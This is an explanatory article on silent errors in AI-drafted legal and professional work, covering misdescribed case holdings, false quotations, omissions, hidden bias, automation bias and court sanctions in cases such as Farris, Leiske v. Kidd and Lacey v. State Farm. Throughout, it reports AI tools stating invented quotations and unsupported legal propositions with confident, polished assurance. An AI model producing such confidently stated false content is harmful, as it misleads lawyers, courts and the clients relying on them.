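# Silent errors and hidden bias in AI output used for legal and professional work

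## What silent errors are and why they escape notice

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can cite a court case that does not exist, an error anyone can find by looking up the case. It can also misdescribe what the court decided in a real case. Looking up that case only confirms that it exists, so the error goes unnoticed until somebody reads the judgment.

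The misdescribed case is a silent error, a mistake in AI output that looks like correct work, so nothing prompts the user to check it. The invented case is a visible failure, a mistake that is apparent, like a refusal, a crash or a page of garbled text. The difference matters more as professionals use AI for more of their drafting. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' AI rules, cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and a later one that put organisation-wide use at roughly 40% in 2026.

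### Terms for the output and for the reader

Both mistakes count as hallucinations, the usual word for content that a language model presents as fact although it is false or has no support in its sources. The term is broad, so Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, reviewed court decisions about faulty filings and sorted the citation errors into five types: citations that lead to no case, combine the name of one case with the reference of another, point to the wrong page, quote words that the judgment does not contain, or name a real case that does not support the point. An answer with the last type of error is called misgrounded, meaning that it cites a real source that does not support its claim.

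Liu and colleagues then planted such errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and asked AI systems to find them. All but the smallest system found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. Results varied more on misquotations and misdescribed holdings. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025 version) found 95% of the misquotations and 83% of the misdescribed holdings, while weaker models found about half. No system was reliable on page numbers, partly because free legal databases often lack them. Although GPT-5 was thorough, only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error.

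A claim with no basis in its source is harder to spot than a claim the source contradicts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave several models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, together with one-line descriptions that the decision supported, contradicted or did not address. The best models classified up to 97% of the descriptions correctly. Across the models, though, unsupported descriptions were harder to classify than contradicted ones, and the models did worst when a description mentioned a plausible precedent that the court had never cited. This is likely because a checker can find the passage that contradicts a claim, but has to read the whole judgment to be sure that nothing supports it. Both studies tested software, mostly on errors that the researchers had planted, so the percentages do not apply to human reviewers.

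All of these are errors of commission, meaning the output contains something wrong. An error of omission leaves out something the output should contain, such as a controlling case or a fact that would change the advice. Hidden bias is a systematic slant that appears only when someone compares many outputs, even if none of them contains a mistake.

Other terms describe the reader. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is something people do, while trust is something they feel. A lawyer who distrusts a tool still over-relies on it if she files its faulty draft unread to meet a deadline. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams splits it into two measurable rates: how often a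 person accepts correct output, and how often she catches incorrect output, which is her catch rate. A high catch rate can be misleading on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but gets no benefit from the tool.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it expresses 90% confidence. Users are well calibrated when they trust a tool on the tasks it does well and check it on the rest. Over-reliance can come from time pressure or from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid and discount evidence against it.

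Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these measures are harder to apply to long documents, because a reader seldom accepts or rejects a whole text. She may adopt the argument, drop one citation and keep another that is wrong. Counting the errors she catches therefore makes more sense for a brief or a memo than counting the documents she rejects.

### Frequency, severity and detectability

Engineers who study machine failures rate each possible failure by how often it happens, how severe its consequences are, and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. This method, called failure mode and effects analysis, has its own international standard, and Williams applies its three measures to legal AI. He found that existing studies of legal tools mostly measure frequency. They count wrong answers for particular products at particular times, but do not grade the severity of errors or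 measure how readily a reviewer would notice them.

An invented example shows how far a bare error count can mislead. Suppose a firm tries two drafting tools on 100 memos each. Tool A makes 10 errors, all obvious, such as citations to cases that do not exist, and reviewers catch 9. One survives. Tool B makes 4 errors, all subtle, such as real cases with the holding overstated, and reviewers catch 1. Three survive. In general:

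surviving errors = errors made × (1 − catch rate)

For Tool A that is 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1, and for Tool B it is 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3. Tool B is wrong less than half as often as Tool A, but three times as many of its errors end up in finished work. Tool B would match Tool A if reviewers caught three of its four errors or, with the same reviewers, if its error rate fell to about 1.3 in 100.

The firm would have trouble seeing this in its own records, which contain only the errors reviewers caught. They caught nine from Tool A and one from Tool B, so Tool B looks nine times better. Public tallies have the same defect. The best-known database of AI hallucinations in court filings held about 2,300 incidents when Williams wrote, and it included only errors that somebody had noticed.

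Severity can change the ranking again. Tool A's one undetected error may be an invented case in a filed brief, which can bring a sanction. Tool B's three overstated holdings may never affect an outcome, or the client's whole claim may rest on one of them. To compare the tools properly, a firm would have to estimate how often each kind of error occurs, how often it gets past review and how much harm it then causes.

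How often errors occur and how easy they are to detect can also change independently as models change. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and counted citations that led to no case or to the wrong one. The rate fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Over the same period, the models shifted away from citing landmark decisions. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had itself been cited more than 500 times, but for some later models that figure was as low as 105. A lawyer is less likely to remember what an obscure case held, so she has to look it up to spot an error.

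Researchers can't easily measure how much failure goes unnoticed in everyday use, because they see the conversation but not what the user noticed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Complaints were most over-represented in software development, where mistakes are easy to verify and many users know enough to object.

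The 79% is probably too high as an estimate of silent error. A user who spots a mistake and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believes it, and abrupt departure was the most common pattern. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share fell to 50%. They also ran 2,000 of the old prompts through newer models, and the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still labelled invisible, but no user replied to the new answers, so that label is based only on the text and is less certain than the drop in the failure rate.

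### Omissions and hidden bias

A reviewer can check for errors of commission by comparing each sentence with its source, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. Suppose a memo on a filing deadline describes four cases accurately but leaves out a later appeal decision that overruled two of them. If the reviewer only compares each description with its case, all four pass. Nothing in the memo points to the missing decision, so to find it the reviewer would have to redo the research that the lawyer gave to the tool.

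Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot meet a lawyer's duty here, even in principle. That is a little too strong, because a specialist may notice at once that a leading case is missing. But she relies on research she did for an earlier matter, which will not help her notice the absence of a decision newer or more obscure than the ones she knows. Such omissions are a practical problem in New York, where a judge has named the neglect of controlling appellate authority as a major fault of AI-generated filings. Repeating the research would expose the gap but use up much of the time the tool had saved.

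Lawyers can measure omissions when they are searching a fixed set of documents. In technology-assisted review, software sorts such a set into documents that are relevant to a lawsuit and documents that are not. People label a sample by hand and use it to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents that the software found. Lawyers can't measure omissions from a generated memo this way because nobody has a complete list of what it should contain.

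With hidden bias, a single output may contain no error. In another invented case, a tool recommends settlement sums for injury claims. For comparable injuries, its recommendations average £20,000 for claimants with English surnames and £19,000 for claimants with foreign ones, with a standard deviation of £2,000 in each group. A recommendation of £19,000 is unremarkable for either group, so a reviewer who knows the field would sign it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer would have to compare about 63 files from each group. A more direct method is a counterfactual test, which runs the same file twice with only the surname changed and compares the sums. Repeating this over a set of files removes the ordinary differences between claims that hide the gap. A reviewer who works through files one at a time makes neither comparison and so is unlikely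 to notice the bias.

### Why fluent text misleads

Errors in a language model's output can escape notice because its wrong passages can be as neat as its right ones. Readers often judge unfamiliar writing by its surface, which works reasonably well with human authors because exact detail takes them effort. Someone who gives a page number has usually opened the volume, and someone who writes three orderly paragraphs on a point of procedure has usually thought about it. Careless writers tend to leave vague references and muddled sentences, which show a reviewer where to look. But a language model generates a page number the same way it generates any other text, whether or not the page supports the claim.

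Ibrahim and colleagues describe users who mistake polished style for reliability. Citations, tidy structure and an assertive tone make an answer read as if an expert wrote it, and readers take a statement without hedges as a confident one. Potts and Sudhof often found a related pattern, which they call the confidence trap. The AI gives a wrong answer with complete assurance, often with real-sounding sources and precise detail, and the user accepts it.

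The psychological half of this account has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but found no studies that had tested this directly. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the surrounding output becomes more convincing. If they are right, improvement tends to turn a Tool A into a Tool B, and whether the user benefits depends on how far the error rate falls relative to the catch rate.

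### Automation bias before language models

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. It was 94% reliable, and the students knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid still raised overall scores from 83.7 correct responses in 100 to 88.7. Students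 who used it estimated its reliability at only about 81%, so an exaggerated belief in it cannot explain the lapses. This literature calls the missed events omission errors and the wrongly followed instructions commission errors. In discussions of AI output, the same terms describe faults in the text rather than lapses by the user. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found both kinds of lapse among users of clinical software, who missed prescribing errors that it did not flag and followed alerts that were wrong, although correct alerts sharply reduced their errors.

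The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It adds that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since the January 2025 edition, and that the size and persistence of the effect appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for the result. The report attributes the bias partly to mental shortcuts, and cites an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. When an AI tool misdescribes a judgment, a reviewer has to make extra effort just to find the error.

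## Two court briefs that misdescribed real cases

The best-known AI error in a court filing was easy to detect. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in a New York federal court, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for precedents, and he and a colleague submitted a filing that cited six cases the chatbot had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers and their firm in June 2023, according to the Maryland State Bar Association's *NY Lawyers and Law Firm Sanctioned for Citing Fake Cases* (2023). One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2018 ruling of a federal appeals court. Anyone who looked it up in a legal database would have found at most an unrelated case with a similar name.

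The airline's lawyers told the court that the cases did not exist, but the two lawyers kept defending them. Castel found that the two had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that has compared the main sanction orders.

When Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an example, the two main American research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first loaded its full text and turned its citations into links, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days, both had replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning on decisions that discuss AI-generated citations. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling about the same danger. These precautions work because an invented case has no entry in the database, so they don't help when a lawyer misdescribes a real case.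 In 2026, two American courts had to deal with briefs that did this.

### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky. The trial judge found that he played a leading role in drug trafficking and applied an enhancement, which raises the offence level that judges use to calculate a sentence. Farris appealed against the enhancement, and his court-appointed lawyer filed a main brief and a reply. Three Sixth Circuit judges postponed the question of his sentence and wrote only about those briefs in *United States v. Farris* (2026). The lawyer cited only real sources, but he included three quotations that were not real and misdescribed both of the precedents he relied on.

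| Source | Claim in the brief | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary to the sentencing guideline on leadership roles | "Mere presence or knowledge of the offense" does not make someone a participant | The quoted sentence is not in the commentary |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The Sixth Circuit reversed an enhancement because "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient" | The Sixth Circuit upheld the enhancement, and the quotation is not in the judgment |
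| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The Sixth Circuit vacated an enhancement because there was no evidence that the defendant "directed or supervised anyone else" | The Sixth Circuit vacated it over a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant had conceded that he directed and supervised others, and the quotation is not in the judgment |

These errors take different amounts of work to find. A text search of the cited document reveals a false quotation in seconds. Checking that *Washington* exists and concerns leadership enhancements doesn't reveal the false claim about it, but reading how the appeal ended does. The error about *Anthony* is the hardest of the three to find because the brief correctly names the case, identifies its topic, and says that the court vacated the enhancement. A reader has to check the court's reasoning to learn that it did so for a different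 reason, on facts that were the opposite of those in the brief.

The judges first suspected AI because the lawyer had filed the main brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI platform. They found the three quotations later, while reviewing the substance of the appeal. They then searched other authorities for similar wording, in case he had attached a real quotation to the wrong source, and found none. The judges credit the discovery to their own review and mention no objection from the prosecution, so renaming the file would have removed the first reason anyone had to look. Even then, the judges might well have noticed the errors, since they would have read the briefs anyway.

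On 23 February 2026 the court ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain how he had written the briefs. He said that a member of staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then spent six hours adding to it in the same file. He prepared the reply brief in the same way, and two of the false quotations appeared again. He had practised for 40 years without any disciplinary finding, and his office had acquired the tool only the previous August.

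He spent six hours working on the draft, so he did not file the machine's text unread. But adding to an argument is different from checking its sources, and someone who builds on a draft has usually accepted it as a starting point. He admitted that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the tool's output.

A Kansas lawyer in *Lexos v. Overstock* described the same experience more exactly. His Texas colleagues sent him several drafts on the day they were due, and the filings turned out to contain defective AI-generated citations. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026), he read the drafts in full and broadly understood the arguments, but he did not check the citations because none of them "drew [his] attention".

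The Sixth Circuit rejected any suggestion that the offence was less serious because the cited authorities were real. It said that a lawyer must verify both the citations and the propositions he puts before a court, whatever tool he used, and that this lawyer could not leave the supervision of AI output to unnamed staff. The judges added that products from trusted suppliers still carry the risk, and cited an audit that had found frequent errors in commercial legal research tools. They refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from it, referred him for possible discipline and informed the Kentucky bar. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

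### Leiske v. Kidd

The lawyer in *Farris* admitted the errors after the court had found them, whereas a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* tried to correct such errors himself. The case, in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, concerned advancement, the payment of a person's legal costs while litigation is under way. On 22 January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers, from the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief defending an order in their clients' favour. Five days later the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

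The next day, the lawyer who signed the brief admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise it and had not verified the citations before filing. He attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) later said in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that he had removed the quotation marks from the erroneous statements of law but left the statements in place.

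Her example is *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. Even in the corrected brief, the plaintiffs cited it for the principle that people who owe duties to a company almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and does not contain that principle.

Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find but left in a claim that could mislead a judge. A reader can disprove a quotation by searching the judgment for the words. Searching doesn't work for a paraphrase, because even a fair one would not match the text. The only way to check it is to read *Perconti* and decide whether the case supports the claim.

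The defendants wrote to the court again, objecting that their opponents had treated false statements of law as typographical errors. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that the cases were real and supported his arguments, relying on their existence even though that was no longer the main point in dispute. He also accused the other side of seeking a "litigation advantage" and complained that they should have raised the matter with him privately first.

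On 2 February the court ruled for the plaintiffs on advancement but left the question of the AI errors open. Delaware Litigation, a blog on the state's court decisions, remarked that the AI problem now dwarfed the win. The clients had won despite the false propositions, but this did not excuse the errors, because the court's rule on filings concerns what a lawyer certifies when he signs.

Will explained her reasoning in an order of 1 July. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law warrants its legal contentions. She relied on *Mata* for the point that a fictitious citation is not existing law. The duty to inquire is personal, so a lawyer cannot discharge it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She thought the response had made matters worse, since counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving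 the fabricated legal synthesis". She also dismissed the complaint about private discussion, because parties confer to settle disputes between themselves, and there is nothing to settle when one of them has given a court false citations.

She ordered the lawyer and the firm to show why she should not sanction them. The lawyer had to explain who entered the prompts, what he told the people who checked the citations, and whether he had read the judgments before filing the correction. Both apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

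The court ruled on 13 November 2026. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* gives the fullest account of how the checking failed. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and was leading a test of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments. He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations, then filed the brief without reading the authorities or rechecking the citations himself.

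Since July 2025, the firm's written policy had required an experienced lawyer to check all AI output for errors and omissions. More than 200 people at the firm had also taken its AI ethics training. Brinsa reports that Will treated these precautions as exceptional circumstances, which under the court's rules can relieve a firm of joint responsibility. She ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. She did not require him to take a course, because he had already completed several and led the firm's internal training. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, reports the same outcome and quotes a news report saying the court found a lack of care.

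On this account, everyone involved knew about the risk. The firm had a rule that might have caught the errors, and the person who broke it was among the best informed about it. Two people had also checked the citations. Brinsa does not describe what they did, but if they checked only whether each case existed at the cited reference, *Perconti* would have passed.

A court in Oregon had already considered a similar correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, decided in December 2025. It found that lawyers had deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. According to Vaquill, the court called this a coverup. The financial consequences, including any award of the other side's fees, eventually came to about $110,000. The Delaware and Oregon lawyers removed different things, but both kept their legal claims when they no longer had the evidence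 for them.

### What Charlotin's database contains

Figures on how often this happens usually come from a public list kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He collects decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on content hallucinated by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Some entries involve no penalty, since many courts only give a warning.

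The list contained 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Williams's figure of about 2,300 is higher, presumably because he looked later. Vaquill counted the American entries and found that 885 (roughly 59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (roughly 39%) involved lawyers. The rest involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others. Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. The median sum, among those entries that include one, is $3,000, so the $2,500 in *Leiske* was unremarkable.

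Charlotin also labels the type of error, and the labels show that cases like *Farris* seldom reach the list. Of 50 decisions dated between 9 and 23 January 2026, 47 involved invented case law and the other three involved false quotations. False quotations appeared in 10 decisions in all. Seventeen decisions involved a misrepresentation of some source, but in all 17 the court had also found an invented case or a false quotation.

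Fifty decisions from two weeks are a small sample, and the overlap may arise because a person who files AI text without reading it will probably submit several kinds of error at once. But the same overlap would also appear if courts mostly discover misdescribed cases while investigating more obvious errors. In *Farris*, too, the false quotations and false holdings came to light together.

The list's growth is also hard to interpret. It held about 712 decisions in late 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Growth then seemed to stop accelerating. Charlotin described a plateau of around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, published in spring 2026.

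Later totals suggest that the plateau may not have lasted. The list had just over 1,400 entries when that article appeared, some time after 19 May. By 10 October it had gained more than 680, or well over 400 a quarter. Some of the new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the increase does not prove that courts are issuing these decisions faster again. Even so, it means the plateau is not good evidence that lawyers have solved the problem.

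Even a real plateau in the number of court decisions could mean either that lawyers are making fewer errors or that their errors are harder to see. Someone who runs a citation checker before filing will remove the invented cases but may leave the misdescribed ones. The same may happen when someone switches from a general chatbot to a research product that works from real judgments. The number of decisions could then level off while the number of misdescribed cases rises.

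### Why caught errors do not give the rate of uncaught ones

Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) compares an early total of 719 cases to a drop in the ocean of American litigation, and suggests that the number would probably remain small even with the undetected ones added. That may be true, but the list cannot support it. For any type of error,

recorded cases = filings with the error × chance that such a filing reaches the list

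Charlotin's count includes only the errors that reach his list, so it can't show how common each type is. Suppose, using made-up figures, that in one year 1,000 briefs cite a case that does not exist and another 1,000 misdescribe a real case, with no brief doing both. If 30% of the first group and 2% of the second reach the list, it will show 300 briefs with invented cases and 20 with misdescribed ones. A reader would conclude that invention is 15 times as common, although the two errors are equally frequent. The list would look the same if 10,000 briefs misdescribed a case and 0.2% of them reached it.

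A filing is counted only if somebody opens the source and notices the problem, the judge thinks it worth writing about, and Charlotin hears of the decision. Even the reported cases are hard to count. In early June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 and Westlaw on 797. About two thirds of Charlotin's cases came from federal courts, although state courts hear far more lawsuits. Federal judges' opinions are easier to find, which probably explains much of that imbalance.

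A misdescribed case is also harder to detect. An opposing lawyer has to read the judgment to discover that *Anthony* depended on a counting method, and she has no particular reason to start with that case.

A judge must also connect the error with AI. Vaquill found that, of the 587 entries for American lawyers, 321 list the tool only as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified". An invented case makes the inference easy, since few lawyers would make up a judgment when anyone can check whether it exists. But lawyers overstated holdings long before language models. A judge who finds an overstated holding may reject the argument as weak without asking what software the lawyer used, and the decision then never enters the list.

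Charlotin's database can omit misdescriptions even in cases it includes. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not establish whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran his own citation-checking software on the brief and found at least two, along with several misrepresentations, but his entry for the case records one invented authority and no misrepresentations.

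The true number of misdescribed cases could be far larger than the list implies, and the gap is probably wider for them than for invented cases. This evidence doesn't establish how many go uncaught. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to draw court filings at random, including briefs that nobody had questioned, and read every authority against the claim it is cited for.

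## Errors that reached court orders and a government report

A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations in the *Leiske* brief before it reached the court, but missed the false ones. *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in a California federal court, shows in more detail how several people can miss the same errors, because the lawyers had to explain under oath what each of them had checked.

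### The brief in Lacey v. State Farm

Jacquelyn Lacey accused State Farm of handling an insurance claim in bad faith, and the company withheld some documents as legally privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to settle such disputes, and he asked for a further brief. Lacey had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. The most senior, Trent Copeland of Ellis George, was preparing for another trial, so he used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini to help compile an outline. On 9 April he emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. The brief that followed five days later had 27 citations. About nine were wrong, according to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

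Copeland had the first chance to catch the errors, but he did not look up the citations before sending the outline, even though he knew the California bar's guidance on the risks of AI. Keian Vahedy, the K&L Gates associate who wrote the first draft, checked the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that somebody there had already checked them. Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave high-level comments on the draft and assumed that somebody would check the citations when preparing the brief for filing. Copeland's firm prepared the brief for filing, but he assumed that the citations had already been checked.

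K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel until they had been trained, and neither Vahedy nor Keech had access. The rule did not help when AI research arrived by email from a trusted colleague at another firm.

Wilner wrote that the brief's authorities persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more. One quotation did not appear in the judgment cited for it, and he could not find one of the cases at all. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later they filed a revised brief that corrected those two errors but left about half a dozen others. Keech later explained that he had thought the errors were probably limited to those Wilner had spotted.

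Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, struck the brief and refused Lacey the documents she wanted, but did not punish any individual lawyer. He blamed the false citations on AI. Copeland said he could not tell whether a tool had produced them or he had copied his research wrongly. A copying mistake could explain a wrong page number, but probably not a quotation from a case that does not exist.

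### Two federal orders withdrawn in July 2025

Wilner wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order. That summer, AI errors did reach the orders of two federal judges. On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors, which Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that did not appear in the cited sources, and others to judgments that did not contain them. The opinion, which addressed whether to dismiss the case, also made the serious mistake of reporting that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

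On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, his order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law, made factual claims that the record did not support and mentioned four people who had no part in the case. The state attorney general's office pointed out the errors, and Wingate took the order off the public docket and replaced it.

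They explained themselves in October, in letters that the committee published. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, against the school's policy and his own, which he had given his staff only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both said that their drafts normally go through several rounds of review, but that these were early drafts that had skipped review and should never have been docketed.

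On this account, the errors got through because the usual review didn't happen, so the two orders don't show how well that review works. Neither judge explained how an early draft was issued as a ruling or said whether he had read it first. The letters, dated a day apart, describe this step in almost identical sentences, so they may not be independent.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts would expose an invented case, but they would not have revealed the errors in his order, which concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. A second clerk might have caught those. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and strengthened his review process. Senator Grassley had complained that the replacement opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, and Neals corrected him by quoting the footnote that did.

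### Orders that lawyers drafted for judges

Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). One side's AI errors can therefore end up directly in a ruling. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals decision, concerns an apparent example. Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before giving notice by publication. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written the order, and she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing.

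Shahid raised this on appeal. Lynch did not address it, and 11 of the 15 citations in her brief were fictitious or irrelevant. One fictitious citation supported a request that Shahid pay her legal fees. The appeals court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500, vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

It helped Shahid that the error was obvious. Georgia's appeal courts presume that a trial judge followed the law, and an appellant can seldom overcome that presumption without a transcript of the hearing, which Shahid did not supply. She overcame it because both cases cited in the order were fictitious, which the appeal judges treated as a defect visible in the order itself. She would probably have had a harder time if the order had misdescribed two real cases.

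The appeal judges did not decide who had put the fictitious cases into the order, and they only suspected AI. There is less doubt on both points in a 2026 murder case. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026), a Georgia Supreme Court opinion, describes an order that denied a new trial to a woman serving a life sentence. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had drafted most of it. Nine of its citations led to no case or to one that did not support the point. The trial judge issued the order in September 2025, and the problem became public six months later, when the chief justice questioned Leslie at a hearing (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). She replied that she did not believe those citations had been in the version she submitted. Nine days later, she admitted in an affidavit that she had drafted it with AI and had not verified the citations.

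Even then, it took several attempts to find all the errors. The justices had listed nine citations, Leslie reported 12 more from her trial briefs, and the justices then found at least one that she had missed. They suspended her from practising before their court for six months and ruled that neither side's lawyers could draft the new order. That removes one source of error, but it moves the drafting to the judge's chambers, and the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi began in judges' chambers.

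Another Georgia case, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, followed in June. *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the Court of Appeals on an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. The trial judge had not noticed that the order misquoted cases, relied on at least one invented case and omitted binding Georgia precedent.

### How many judges use AI

The best figures on judges' own use of AI come from a survey by Northwestern University and the New York City Bar Association. The researchers wrote to 502 randomly selected federal judges in late 2025, and 112 replied, according to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Of those, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Williams adds that 30% used AI for legal research, the kind of work that went wrong in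 Neals's chambers. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three permitted or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20% banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it. The judges also reported that adoption was outpacing training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

These percentages describe only the judges who answered. Among all the judges surveyed, the share who used AI could range from 14%, if none of the 390 who did not answer used it, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply. The survey also left out state courts, where all three Georgia orders originated.

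### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Similar errors got past a consultancy and its client in Australia. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. Letters and emails in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025) show that six pages of the report cited one or other of two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. They also show that the report cited an article by another academic that appeared not to exist. It gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title and used it to support a point about modular system design, although Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. The report also contained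 a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Newsday (2025).

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. He knew the people and their research. Someone outside the field would have seen real authors and believable titles, and would have had to look up each work to learn that it was false. The department heard about the errors from a journalist on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report.

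Deloitte then told the government that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had likely contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. It complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without saying that AI was the cause. Deloitte acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked for the final instalment back, A$97,587.11 of a fee of about A$440,000, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In November, Fortune (2025) reported that similar errors had been found in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

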